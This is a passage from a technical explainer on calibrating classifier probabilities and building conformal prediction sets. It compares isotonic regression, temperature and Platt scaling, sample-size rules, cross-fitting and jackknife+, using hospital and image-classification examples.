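*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, from August 2026, uses conformal prediction more directly. It builds a conformal set for the new outcome, then refits isotonic regression only with outcomes from that set. A 90% set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, and when it does, the resulting interval contains the calibrated prediction. Under assumptions about the shape of the true relation, the interval's width shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

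Leaving out unlikely outcomes makes the intervals shorter, but it can bring back overconfidence. If the raw scores of the ten cases are used as probabilities, the conformal threshold for 90% coverage is 0.75. A new case with a score of 0.97 then gets a prediction set containing only "event". Only the fit with label 1 remains, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1, which is also what plain isotonic regression gives. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows the interval to miss the calibrated prediction 10% of the time.

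*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) combines the methods to reduce confident mistakes. It uses conformal prediction to separate predictions that are probably correct from those that are probably wrong, then applies ordinary isotonic regression to the first group and a version that makes the class probabilities more equal to the second. This led to fewer such mistakes on two image datasets, which makes it easier to flag cases for human review. But lowering a probability below the observed rate makes it less calibrated, so these outputs are better suited to triage than to estimating risk.

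### Does calibrating first improve conformal sets?

A simpler combination is to correct the probabilities and then build conformal sets from them. Researchers often apply temperature scaling first, assuming that better probabilities give better sets. The coverage guarantee still holds if the correction and the conformal threshold are computed from separate cases. Using the same cases for both tends to make the threshold too low, as does overlap between the calibration and training cases.

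With two classes, the correction often leaves the prediction sets unchanged. Suppose g is a strictly increasing correction of the event's probability p, and the nonconformity score is one minus the label's probability. For the label "event", the score changes from 1 − p to 1 − g(p). For "no event", it changes from p to g(p). Temperature scaling treats the two labels symmetrically, so 1 − g(p) = g(1 − p), and every nonconformity score s becomes g(s). The scores keep their order and the threshold t becomes g(t), so every prediction set stays the same.

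A correction that isn't symmetric, such as Platt scaling, can change how the scores for "event" rank against those for "no event". If each class has its own threshold, any strictly increasing correction leaves the sets unchanged, because the method never compares scores across classes. With a single threshold, the sets can change. Correcting the hospital's predictions from 20% and 60% to 35% and 45% leaves its sets the same at the 80% and 90% targets. At a 50% target, however, patients in the higher-risk group would get "no complication" instead of "complication", because their corrected risk is below one half.

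Isotonic regression gives all cases in a block the same probability, so they also get the same prediction set, even if their raw scores would have separated them. Calibrating first can therefore make the prediction sets slightly coarser.

With more than two classes, even temperature scaling can change how cases rank by top probability. Suppose one image has two labels with probabilities of 0.50 each, and another has one label at 0.52 and four at 0.12 each. With T = 2, the first image's top probability stays at 0.50, but the second's falls to 0.34 because scaling raises the probabilities of its four weaker labels.

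In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) measured how temperature scaling affects conformal prediction for six neural networks trained on three image collections. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the validation images to fit the temperature, another 10% to set a threshold for 90% coverage, and the rest to evaluate the prediction sets. The table gives the average number of labels per set before and after temperature scaling for four of the networks.

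| Images and network | Fitted T | Sets based on 1 − p | Adaptive sets (APS) | Regularised sets (RAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.34, 11.1 | 2.71, 4.30 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73, 2.76 | 9.6, 11.3 | 4.70, 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.31, 9.14 | 2.88, 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.04, 1.13 | 0.98, 1.05 |

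Sets based on 1 − p hardly changed in size, but adaptive sets grew, by more than 70% in two of these rows. The increase came from many images rather than a few extreme ones. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger sets, about half saw no change, and a small minority got smaller ones.

These networks were overconfident, so the fitted temperatures were above 1 and moved probability from the top label to the others. An adaptive set adds labels until their total probability reaches the threshold, so after scaling it takes more labels to reach a given threshold. The threshold also falls, but usually not by enough to compensate, because it depends on hard images whose probabilities are already spread out. In an extreme example, a hard image has ten equally likely labels and sets the threshold at 0.90. An easy image has one label at 0.90 and ten at 0.01, so its set contains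 only the top label. A temperature of 2 leaves the hard image's probabilities and the threshold unchanged, but the easy image's top probability drops to 0.49 and its set grows to ten labels.

Although the sets grew larger, coverage became more even across classes. Dabah and Tirer averaged the gap between actual and target coverage over the 5% of classes where it was largest. For adaptive sets with ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced this gap from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. Even coverage is the reason for using adaptive sets, so this improvement at least partly makes up for their larger size.

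Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same pattern with six calibration methods on a ResNet50 for CIFAR-100. All six at least halved the expected calibration error of 8.8%, but they also enlarged the adaptive sets from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. The two largest increases came from methods that change how the network is trained, so calibration may not be the only cause. Platt, temperature and vector scaling, which do not change the trained network, enlarged the sets to between 6.7 and 7.8 labels. Calibration again had no clear effect on sets based on 1 − p.

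Xi and colleagues also propose choosing the temperature to make the sets small instead of making the probabilities accurate. On ImageNet, lowering T from 1.3 to 0.5 cut one network's adaptive sets from about 20 labels to 5. They prove that an upper bound on the average set size falls with the temperature, which supports this result but doesn't guarantee that the size itself falls. At extremely low temperatures the sets grow again, because the computer rounds small probabilities to zero and can't rank the unlikely labels.

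In a later version of their work, Dabah and Tirer show that set size also peaks at high temperatures and then declines. They recommend using one temperature for the probabilities that users see and another for the conformal step. In the conformal step, a low temperature tends to give smaller sets, and a higher one tends to give more even coverage. Neither group tested isotonic regression or two-class risk models, where the symmetry argument gives little reason to expect larger sets.

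## How many labelled cases does a calibration set need?

Isotonic regression needs more labelled cases than temperature scaling or conformal prediction, largely because it estimates an event rate for every block, while the other two each estimate a single number. The size of the calibration set also depends on how precise the result has to be and how rare the event is.

### The 1,000-case rule for isotonic regression

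The distribution-free bound on isotonic regression's calibration error is too loose to set a sample size, so the usual advice comes from an experiment. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) trained nine kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from each of eight two-class problems, in which between 3% and 53% of cases were positive. They then calibrated the classifiers with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, using separate sets that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases. They ran ten trials per problem and averaged the squared error over the eight problems for each kind of classifier.

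On small calibration sets, Platt scaling had lower error than isotonic regression for all nine classifiers. Isotonic regression caught up at between about 200 and 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier, and was always at least as good with 1,000 or more.

Isotonic regression stops doing worse than Platt scaling at 1,000 cases, though people often read this as the number that makes isotonic regression accurate. Above 1,000 cases, the two methods were virtually indistinguishable for boosted trees and support vector machines, whose errors have the S-shape that Platt scaling assumes, and isotonic regression did better for naive Bayes. Logistic regression, neural networks and bagged trees (averages of trees trained on resampled data) were already well calibrated. Neither method helped them much even with the largest calibration sets, and both did harm with small ones. A hospital with a well-calibrated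 model and 100 labelled cases should probably not recalibrate it.

Using squared error also hides the infinite log losses that isotonic regression can produce. Vovk and colleagues found such losses with calibration sets of 1,000 cases, which are large enough to meet the rule.

The rule still appears in the scikit-learn user guide, which cites the 2005 paper and says isotonic regression should do as well as Platt scaling or better above about 1,000 cases. The reference page for *CalibratedClassifierCV*, the library's calibration tool, advises against isotonic regression when the calibration set is far smaller than that. The tool uses Platt scaling by default.

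### Why isotonic regression needs more cases than a curve

An event rate estimated from N cases has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N), where r is the true rate. To know a 10% risk to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the analyst needs

N = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 860

cases, all in the same narrow band of scores. A calibration set of 1,000 cases spread over ten bands has only about 100 in each, which leaves an uncertainty of about six points around a 10% risk. Isotonic regression with 1,000 cases can therefore have a good average error and still be well off for a particular group of patients.

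A two-parameter curve needs fewer cases because every case helps fit the whole curve. Patients with high scores affect the estimate for patients with low scores, which is useful if the curve has the right shape.

The Brier score shows how large this advantage is. A bin with N of the n calibration cases has an expected squared estimation error of r(1 − r)/N. It holds N/n of the cases, so it adds r(1 − r)/n to the expected Brier score. That is at most 1/(4n), whatever the bin's size, so k bins add at most k/(4n). For a fitted logistic curve, the same limit holds approximately with k = 2. Isotonic regression uses the labels to choose its blocks, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

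| Calibration cases | Isotonic blocks (assumed) | Cost of estimation, isotonic | Cost of estimation, Platt | Platt's curve can be off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 4 points |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 2 points |

The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the shape of Platt's curve at which the two methods would tie. More data doesn't reduce that error, but it does reduce the error in estimating isotonic regression's blocks. With 100 cases, Platt's curve can be off by nine points and still match isotonic regression, but with 8,000 it can be off by only two. The crossover therefore depends on how badly the logistic curve fits, and the figure of 1,000 cases is an average from eight old datasets. An analyst whose reliability diagram clearly doesn't follow a logistic curve could reasonably switch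 to isotonic regression sooner.

### The smallest set that works for conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can rule out a label only if the rank of its threshold, ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, is at most n. This is the case when (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which simplifies to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A calibration set needs at least 9 labelled cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. The marginal guarantee holds at these sizes and even below them, so papers often present conformal prediction as suitable for any amount of data.

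Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that this guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it applies to a hospital that repeatedly collects new ones. A real hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients. If that threshold is too low, the prediction sets for all those patients have too little coverage.

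### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The size of this risk has an exact formula if the calibration cases are independent and no nonconformity scores tie. For a fixed threshold, coverage is the share of the population whose true label has a nonconformity score at or below it. Now replace each calibration score with the share of the population at or below that score. These shares behave like n random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and coverage is the kth smallest of them, where k is the rank of the threshold. Coverage therefore follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

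coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage derived earlier. The standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/n), so cutting it in half takes four times as many cases. For a 90% target, the formula gives these figures:

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Calibration sets with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
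| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Practically none |

Kladny and colleagues observed this spread when they trained a classifier on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes, then calibrated it many times on small separate sets. With 10 images per calibration set, average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed in theory, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% predicted by the formula. With 200 images, such shortfalls had almost disappeared.

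In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Angelopoulos and Bates use the same distribution, which they credit to Vovk, to recommend about 1,000 calibration cases. With that many, coverage for a 90% target is typically between 88% and 92%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) adopts the same number and puts the probability of coverage in that range at about 96%. The 1,000-case rule for isotonic regression matches this number only by coincidence, since it comes from a comparison with Platt scaling, while the conformal recommendation comes from a formula and a judgement that two points either way is close enough. For coverage within one point of 90%, with 90% confidence, an analyst needs about 2,400 cases.

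For other situations there are bounds that hold even when scores tie. Vovk's figure of 86% for 1,000 cases comes from one of them, by which coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − e^(−2nγ²). The same margin γ applies to every coverage target, which is wasteful for strict ones. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a bound that takes the target into account. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

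8 ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ) / n).

Duchi also gives a slightly tighter bound. The table compares it with the older bound and the Beta distribution for 1,000 cases at 95% confidence.

| Target | Older bound | Duchi's bound | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 98.4% |

The Beta distribution gives the best figure in both rows, so there is no reason to use either bound for an ordinary threshold without ties. Duchi's result is more useful for showing that the error is of order √(α(1 − α)/n) and that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Similar proofs cover thresholds that vary with a patient's features, where the simple ranking argument fails. That argument also fails for the method in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026), which gives calibration cases different weights that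 depend on the data. Its coverage bounds therefore need extra terms for the error in estimating averages from the sample.

### Guarantees for a single small calibration set

A larger calibration set brings coverage closer to the target, but coverage can still fall slightly short. With a 90% target, nearly half of all calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, even when they are large. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 100 calibration cases, about 46% of conformal predictors have coverage below 90%, and about 10% have coverage below 86%.

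Their remedy, from December 2025, is to choose a minimum coverage c and a confidence level, then raise the threshold until the calibration set meets both. If the threshold is the calibration value of rank m, coverage falls below c with probability

P(Binomial(n, c) ≥ m),

the chance of at least m successes in n trials that each succeed with probability c. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the analyst takes the smallest m that brings this probability down to 5% or less. With 100 cases, m is 96 instead of the usual 91. Average coverage rises from 90% to 95%, and the prediction sets grow accordingly. With 1,000 cases, average coverage only has to rise to about 91.5%.

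The minimum sample size for this guarantee is about three times that for the marginal guarantee. The highest possible threshold is the largest calibration value, and with that threshold, coverage falls below c with probability cⁿ. For 90% coverage, setting 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives a minimum of 29 cases. The minimum is 59 for 95% coverage and 299 for 99%.

Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees for a single calibration set useful only when the set is very large. That seems too pessimistic for a 90% target, since 29 cases are enough for a valid guarantee and 100 give one with moderately larger prediction sets. With 29 cases, though, average coverage is nearly 97%, and a mediocre two-class model may reach that only by giving most patients both labels. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction sets may be too large to be informative, and suggest accepting lower minimum coverage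 or less confidence.

The size of the prediction sets also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) shows that this variation is worst for methods that adapt the threshold to each patient's features, because only the most similar calibration cases have much influence. Its method reduces the variation by using unlabelled cases from the same population and labelled cases from a related task, such as low-risk patients when high-risk ones are scarce. A tuning parameter sets how much the threshold relies on the related task. Relying on it heavily makes set sizes steadier, but coverage may fall short if the two tasks differ.

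### Rare outcomes

If 2% of patients have a complication, a calibration set of 1,000 holds only about 20 events. With 20 events, the estimated overall rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. Dividing the patients into score bands leaves even fewer events for each estimate. For a rare event, precision depends mainly on the number of events, because the relative standard error of a rate is about 1/√(number of events), or 22% with 20 events and 10% with 100.

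Isotonic regression can underestimate the risk for patients with the lowest scores. Suppose none of the 300 lowest-scoring patients has the complication. Their fitted risk is exactly 0, but a group with a true risk of 1%, half the hospital's average, would have no events in 300 patients about 5% of the time.

The scikit-learn documentation gives mixed advice on using Platt scaling with very imbalanced data. Its reference page suggests the method for badly calibrated classifiers on such data, because the fitted intercept can shift all the predictions up or down. Its user guide says the method can do poorly there, because the scores of the two classes then have unequal variances. These points can both be true, since an intercept corrects the overall level but the curve may still have the wrong shape.

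Label-conditional conformal prediction sets its threshold for "event" using only the events in the calibration set, so a 95% target requires at least 19 of them. A random sample of 1,000 patients will contain fewer than 19 events about 38% of the time, and the method then has to include "event" in every prediction set. With exactly 20 events, the threshold is the largest of their nonconformity scores. Coverage of future events then varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, and it falls below 90% for 12% of them.

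Reducing the standard deviation to one point takes

0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475

events, or 23,750 patients at 2% prevalence. Accepting two points cuts this to about 119 events and 5,900 patients.

A hospital can get the events without labelling all those patients. Only events count towards the threshold for "event", so the hospital can collect them from several years of records, provided that they resemble future events. This doesn't work directly for isotonic regression, because adding events to the calibration set raises the observed rates. The analyst would have to weight the cases back to the true prevalence.

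### Checking the result

Testing whether the corrected probabilities are calibrated takes more labelled cases, separate from the calibration set. Clinical researchers have studied this problem as part of external validation, which means testing a finished model on new patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows how misleading a small sample can be, using a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. The outcomes are simulated from the model's predictions, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But 100 calibration curves, each from a random sample of 100 patients with about 43 events, scatter widely around the diagonal.

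Most recommendations give the minimum as a number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large real dataset to test six published models. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites Steyerberg's suggestion of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each to detect small but important errors. Van Calster and colleagues noted that the suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve is 200 of each. At 2% prevalence, 10,000 patients are needed to get 200 events.

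Researchers sometimes use these rules instead of calculating a sample size. *External Validation of Surrogate Indices of Fatty Liver in the General Population* reports no formal calculation and relies on having 896 people with fatty liver among 2,159, well above the 200 that the rule requires.

The standard error of the calibration intercept is about 1/√(Σp(1 − p)), where p is each patient's risk. With 100 events and 100 non-events, the 95% confidence interval extends at least 0.28 either side of the estimate, which is about seven percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk. With 200 of each, it extends at least 0.20, or about five points. Reducing that distance to 0.10 requires at least 770 of each.

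The precision of the estimated calibration slope depends on how much the predictions vary, so the number of events alone doesn't determine it. Suppose the predicted log-odds follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and the sample has 200 events and 200 non-events. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the confidence interval for the slope extends about 0.26 either side of the estimate. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it extends about 0.43, and an estimated slope of 0.6 would be compatible with perfect calibration, which has a slope of 1. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derive simple formulas for the intercept, the slope and the AUC under this kind of normality assumption. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that sample sizes from simulations tailored to the model are more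 reliable than fixed rules.

Checking the coverage of conformal sets is simpler, because each test case either has its true label in the set or doesn't. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, each sample contributes about one point of random variation, so measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points around 90%. A result of 88% therefore doesn't indicate a fault. With 100 of each, the standard deviation is 4.2 points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend splitting the available data at random at least 100 times and averaging the coverage, since an average clearly off target suggests a programming error.

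The table lists the main figures. They do not account for the performance a classifier loses when the calibration cases are removed from its training data. Entries marked "theory" come from probability calculations that assume independent cases. The rules of thumb come from experiments or from a judgement about how much error is acceptable, so they could be wrong for a particular model.

| Aim | Method | Cases or events needed | Basis |
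|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error no worse than Platt scaling's | Isotonic regression | About 1,000 cases | Rule of thumb |
| A 10% risk known to within 2 points | Event rate in one score band | About 860 cases in that band | Theory |
| Sets that can exclude a label, at 90%, 95% or 99% coverage | Conformal prediction | 9, 19 or 99 cases | Theory |
| At least 90%, 95% or 99% coverage, with 95% confidence | Conformal prediction with a raised threshold | At least 29, 59 or 299 cases | Theory |
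| Coverage usually between 88% and 92% | Conformal prediction at 90% | About 1,000 cases | Rule of thumb, drawn from theory |
| Coverage of events at 95%, with a standard deviation of 1 point | Label-conditional conformal prediction | 475 events (23,750 cases at 2% prevalence) | Theory |
| A basic check of a clinical risk model | External validation | 100 events, preferably 200 or more | Rule of thumb |
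| A precise calibration curve | External validation | 200 events and 200 non-events | Rule of thumb |
| Calibration intercept known to within 0.1 | External validation | At least 770 events and 770 non-events, if the classes are balanced | Theory (approximate) |

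## What does holding out data cost, and can it be avoided?

Every labelled case held out for calibration leaves one fewer for training the classifier. An analyst with few cases may therefore want to use all of them for both training and calibration. This does little harm with some classifiers but ruins the result with others.

### Calibrating on the training data

Each tree in a random forest trains on a random resample that contains about 63% of the cases. If the trees grow until they fit their resamples perfectly, about 63% of them simply reproduce the label of any given training case, and only the other 37% predict it from other cases. Positive training cases therefore score at least about 0.63 and negative ones at most about 0.37, whatever their features.

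If the analyst fits isotonic regression to these scores, the fitted function maps scores of 0.37 or lower to a probability of 0 and scores of 0.63 or higher to a probability of 1. But no tree has memorised a new patient's label. If 70% of the trees predict a complication for a new patient, the score is 0.70 and the corrected probability is 1, even if only 70% of new patients with that score have the complication.

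Conformal prediction fails in a similar way. The classifier gives the true label of every training case a probability of at least 0.63, so the threshold can't be higher than 0.37. If the true label's probability reaches 0.63 for only 75% of new patients, coverage is at most 75%, whatever the target. Tibshirani (2022) points out in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction* that the coverage proof doesn't apply because the new case isn't exchangeable with cases the classifier has already seen.

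Vovk and colleagues tried using all 32,561 of their training cases both to train classifiers and to calibrate them. They report that this often works well on larger datasets. But it gave very poor results for bagged decision trees, probably because the trees had memorised the training cases. Bagged trees were their best classifier when they calibrated on separate cases.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which reusing training data for calibration is safe for numerical predictions. The main condition is that leaving a case out of training would barely change the model's prediction for that case. Ridge regression, which keeps its coefficients small, can meet this condition, but a model that memorises its training data can't. Without such a condition, coverage can fall to zero.

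### Dividing 2,000 cases

Suppose a hospital wants calibrated probabilities and has 2,000 labelled cases besides its test set. It first trains the classifier on subsets of different sizes to estimate a learning curve. The estimated refinement error after training on m cases is about 0.15 + 10/m, which is 0.160 with 1,000 cases and 0.155 with 2,000.

The other n cases go to calibration. By the approximation in the previous section, estimating the event rates in ten bins adds at most 2.5/n to the Brier score, and fitting Platt's two parameters adds about 0.5/n. The table adds these increases to the 10/m from training and leaves out the constant 0.15. It also shows how much coverage would vary if the hospital used the calibration cases for conformal prediction at 90%.

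| Calibration cases | Training cases | Training cost | Total with ten bins | Total with Platt scaling | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.0056 | 0.0181 | 0.0081 | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 1,600 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 1.5 points |
| 600 | 1,400 | 0.0071 | 0.0113 | 0.0080 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0105 | 0.9 points |

If the two terms are a/m and b/n, their sum is smallest when n/m = √(b/a). For ten bins this ratio is 1/2, so the best calibration set has about 667 cases, compared with about 365 for Platt scaling. A classifier that learned more slowly, with a = 40, would need more of the data for training, and the best calibration set for ten bins would shrink to 400.

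The hospital could also skip calibration and train on everything. The training cost would then be 0.005, plus the calibration error of the raw scores. Binning does better than this only if the raw scores are typically off by more than about eight percentage points, and Platt scaling only if they are off by more than about five. The five-point figure applies if the logistic curve has the right shape.

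Ten bins may be too many here. Gupta and Ramdas proved that, for a slightly randomised form of histogram binning with B bins and n calibration cases, the expected calibration error averaged over calibration sets is at most about √(B/(2n)). With 600 cases, this bound is about 9 percentage points for ten bins and 6.5 for five. They suggest about five bins for 1,000 cases and ten for 5,000.

An analyst can also choose the split by experiment. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, predicted how two brain volumes linked to Alzheimer's disease would change over time, using data on 2,200 people. They tried setting aside between 1% and 30% of the training data for calibration, with five prediction models and coverage targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. For each split, they measured coverage and the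 width of the prediction bands on separate validation data. They chose 20%, or 414 subjects, which met the targets without making the bands too wide.

That choice works better for the whole population than for its smaller groups. Asian subjects made up 4% of the cohort, so a calibration set of 414 would include about 16 of them. That is enough to set a separate threshold for them at 90% coverage, but 95% coverage requires at least 19.

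The best share of data to hold out also depends on what the held-out cases are for. In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hold out half of the data because they use it to train a second model, which predicts where a conformal method's coverage falls short. They average the estimates over five random splits so the result depends less on any one split.

### Cross-fitting

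Cross-fitting uses every case for both training and calibration, but no classifier scores a case it was trained on. The analyst divides the data into K parts, called folds. For each fold, the analyst trains a classifier on the other K − 1 folds and uses it to score the cases in the fold left out.

The CalibratedClassifierCV tool in scikit-learn offers two versions. With 2,000 cases and five folds, its default ensemble version works as follows:

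1. Train a classifier on 1,600 cases.
2. Score the remaining 400 and fit a correction, such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression, to those scores.
3. Repeat for the other four folds, which gives five pairs of a classifier and its correction.
4. For a new case, compute the corrected probability from each pair and average the five.

The single-model version pools the 2,000 held-out scores, fits one correction to them, and applies it to a final classifier trained on all 2,000 cases. If the table's calculation carried over, the total for ten bins would be 10/2,000 + 2.5/2,000 = 0.0063, a little over half the total for the best split.

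That estimate is slightly optimistic because the correction comes from classifiers trained on 1,600 cases, and the final classifier's scores may behave differently. The difference should be small for a stable method such as logistic regression, but a neural network can produce noticeably different scores each time it is retrained. The ensemble version is safer for neural networks because it applies each correction only to the classifier it came from.

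According to the scikit-learn guide, the ensemble should also be slightly more accurate, while the single model is smaller and predicts faster. But each correction in the ensemble uses only 400 cases, which is few for isotonic regression. Averaging reduces the noise, but it can also make the probabilities slightly underconfident, as in a random forest.

A rare class may be missing from one of the five training subsets. The ensemble pair fitted on that subset then gives the class a probability of 0, which lowers an average that should be 0.50 to 0.40. If the class is missing from the 400 held-out cases instead, its correction is fitted without any positive cases. The analyst can avoid both problems by making sure that every fold contains every class.

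Cross-Venn-Abers prediction applies the same idea to the Venn-Abers method. Each fold serves once as the calibration set and gives a pair (p₀, p₁) for the new case. Vovk and colleagues merge the K pairs with geometric means (GM):

p = GM(p₁) / (GM(1 − p₀) + GM(p₁)).

For example, if two folds give the pairs (0.50, 0.75) and (0.60, 0.70), the combined probability is 0.72/(0.45 + 0.72) = 0.62. As with a single pair, the formula makes the total extra log loss the same whichever label is true.

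In a test by Vovk and colleagues with 5,000 cases, cross-Venn-Abers prediction had a lower log loss than a single split of 4,000 and 1,000 for all six classifiers. The improvement was largest for neural networks, from 0.502 to 0.481 bits, and smallest for a single decision tree, from 0.512 to 0.510. Both versions use Venn-Abers prediction, so the gain comes from reusing the data. But the single split guarantees that one of the two probabilities it produces is calibrated, while Vovk and colleagues have only experimental evidence that the cross version is calibrated.

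Histogram binning without sample splitting avoids dividing the calibration set, as described earlier, but that set must still be separate from the training data. Gupta and Ramdas compared it with the version that splits the calibration set, using their credit default data and ten bins. They aimed for probabilities within 0.1 of the true rate for 90% of cases. The version with splitting needed 1,000 calibration cases, and the version without it needed 500. The theoretical requirement fell much further, from about 17,500 cases to 1,500.

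### Reusing data for prediction sets

Full conformal prediction avoids the split and keeps the whole coverage guarantee. For each new case and each possible label, it works as follows:

1. Add the new case, with that label, to all the labelled data.
2. Train the classifier on the enlarged dataset.
3. Compute the nonconformity scores of all n + 1 cases.
4. Keep the label if the new case's score is no higher than the value of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among the other n.

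The classifier has trained on every case it scores, but the scores are still exchangeable because the new case was in the training data too. This only requires that the order of the cases doesn't affect training.

This usually takes too much computation. With two labels and 10,000 new patients, the hospital would have to train 20,000 classifiers, which would take about two weeks at one minute each. Shortcuts exist for a few methods, such as ridge regression. Overfitting also makes the prediction sets too large. A classifier that memorises its training data fits the new case perfectly with either label, so the set always includes both.

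Cross-conformal prediction takes much less computation. It divides the data into K folds and gives each labelled case a nonconformity score from the classifier that didn't train on its fold. To test a label for a new case, it compares each labelled case's score with the new case's score from the same classifier. The label stays in the prediction set if its p-value, which has the same formula as in split conformal prediction, is above α. With 2,000 labelled cases and α = 0.1, the label stays if at least 200 of them fit their own labels at least as badly as the new case fits the candidate label.

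CV+ is a close relative that Barber and colleagues developed for numerical outcomes, and jackknife+ is the version in which every case is its own fold. Suppose the hospital wants to predict the length of a stay. For each labelled patient i, it uses the model that didn't train on i's fold to compute the error on patient i, Rᵢ, and the prediction for the new patient, μᵢ. The interval runs from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the μᵢ − Rᵢ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the μᵢ + Rᵢ.

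The older jackknife uses the same errors but centres the interval on the prediction of a model trained on all the data. It has no guarantee, because predictions for the labelled patients and the new patient come from different kinds of model. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) describes the "+" as a correction that restores symmetry between the two. Romano and colleagues adapted CV+ to class labels, where it follows the same rule as cross-conformal prediction.

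### Why the guarantee falls to 1 − 2α

Jackknife+ guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target is 90%. Barber and colleagues prove this by treating comparisons between cases as a tournament. Suppose there are 99 labelled cases and one new case. For each pair, a model trained on the other 98 scores both cases, and the one with the higher nonconformity score wins. At a 90% target, jackknife+ misses the new case's true label only if that case wins at least 90 of its 99 comparisons.

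If a single model scored all 100 cases, they would have one consistent ranking, and at most ten of them could beat 90 others. With a different model for each pair, the results can be circular: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. More cases can then win 90 games, but not many more. Suppose s cases do. Each of them fails to win at most nine games, so together they fail to win at most 9s. They also play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and at least one player fails to win each of these. Therefore

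s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s,

so s is at most 19. By exchangeability, the new case is one of these with a probability of at most 19%, and coverage is at least 81%.

With K folds, the bound is slightly lower. The table compares the methods for 2,000 labelled cases, two labels, 10,000 new patients and a 90% target.

| Method | Classifiers to train | Labelled cases used to train each | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
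| Split conformal, 400 cases held out | 1 | 1,600 | 90% |
| Cross-conformal or CV+, five folds | 5 | 1,600 | 79.6% |
| Jackknife+ | 2,000 | 1,999 | 80% |
| Full conformal | 20,000 | 2,000 | 90% |

Barber and colleagues also constructed artificial cases in which the coverage of jackknife+ approaches 80%, so no better proof can remove the factor of 2. In practice its coverage is usually close to the target. An analyst who needs a strict 90% guarantee from five-fold CV+ could set the target to about 95.2%, but this would make the sets larger. Romano and colleagues did not make this adjustment, because their sets typically reached 90% without it. In their simulations with ten classes, jackknife+ was the most efficient of their methods, followed by CV+ and then the split version.

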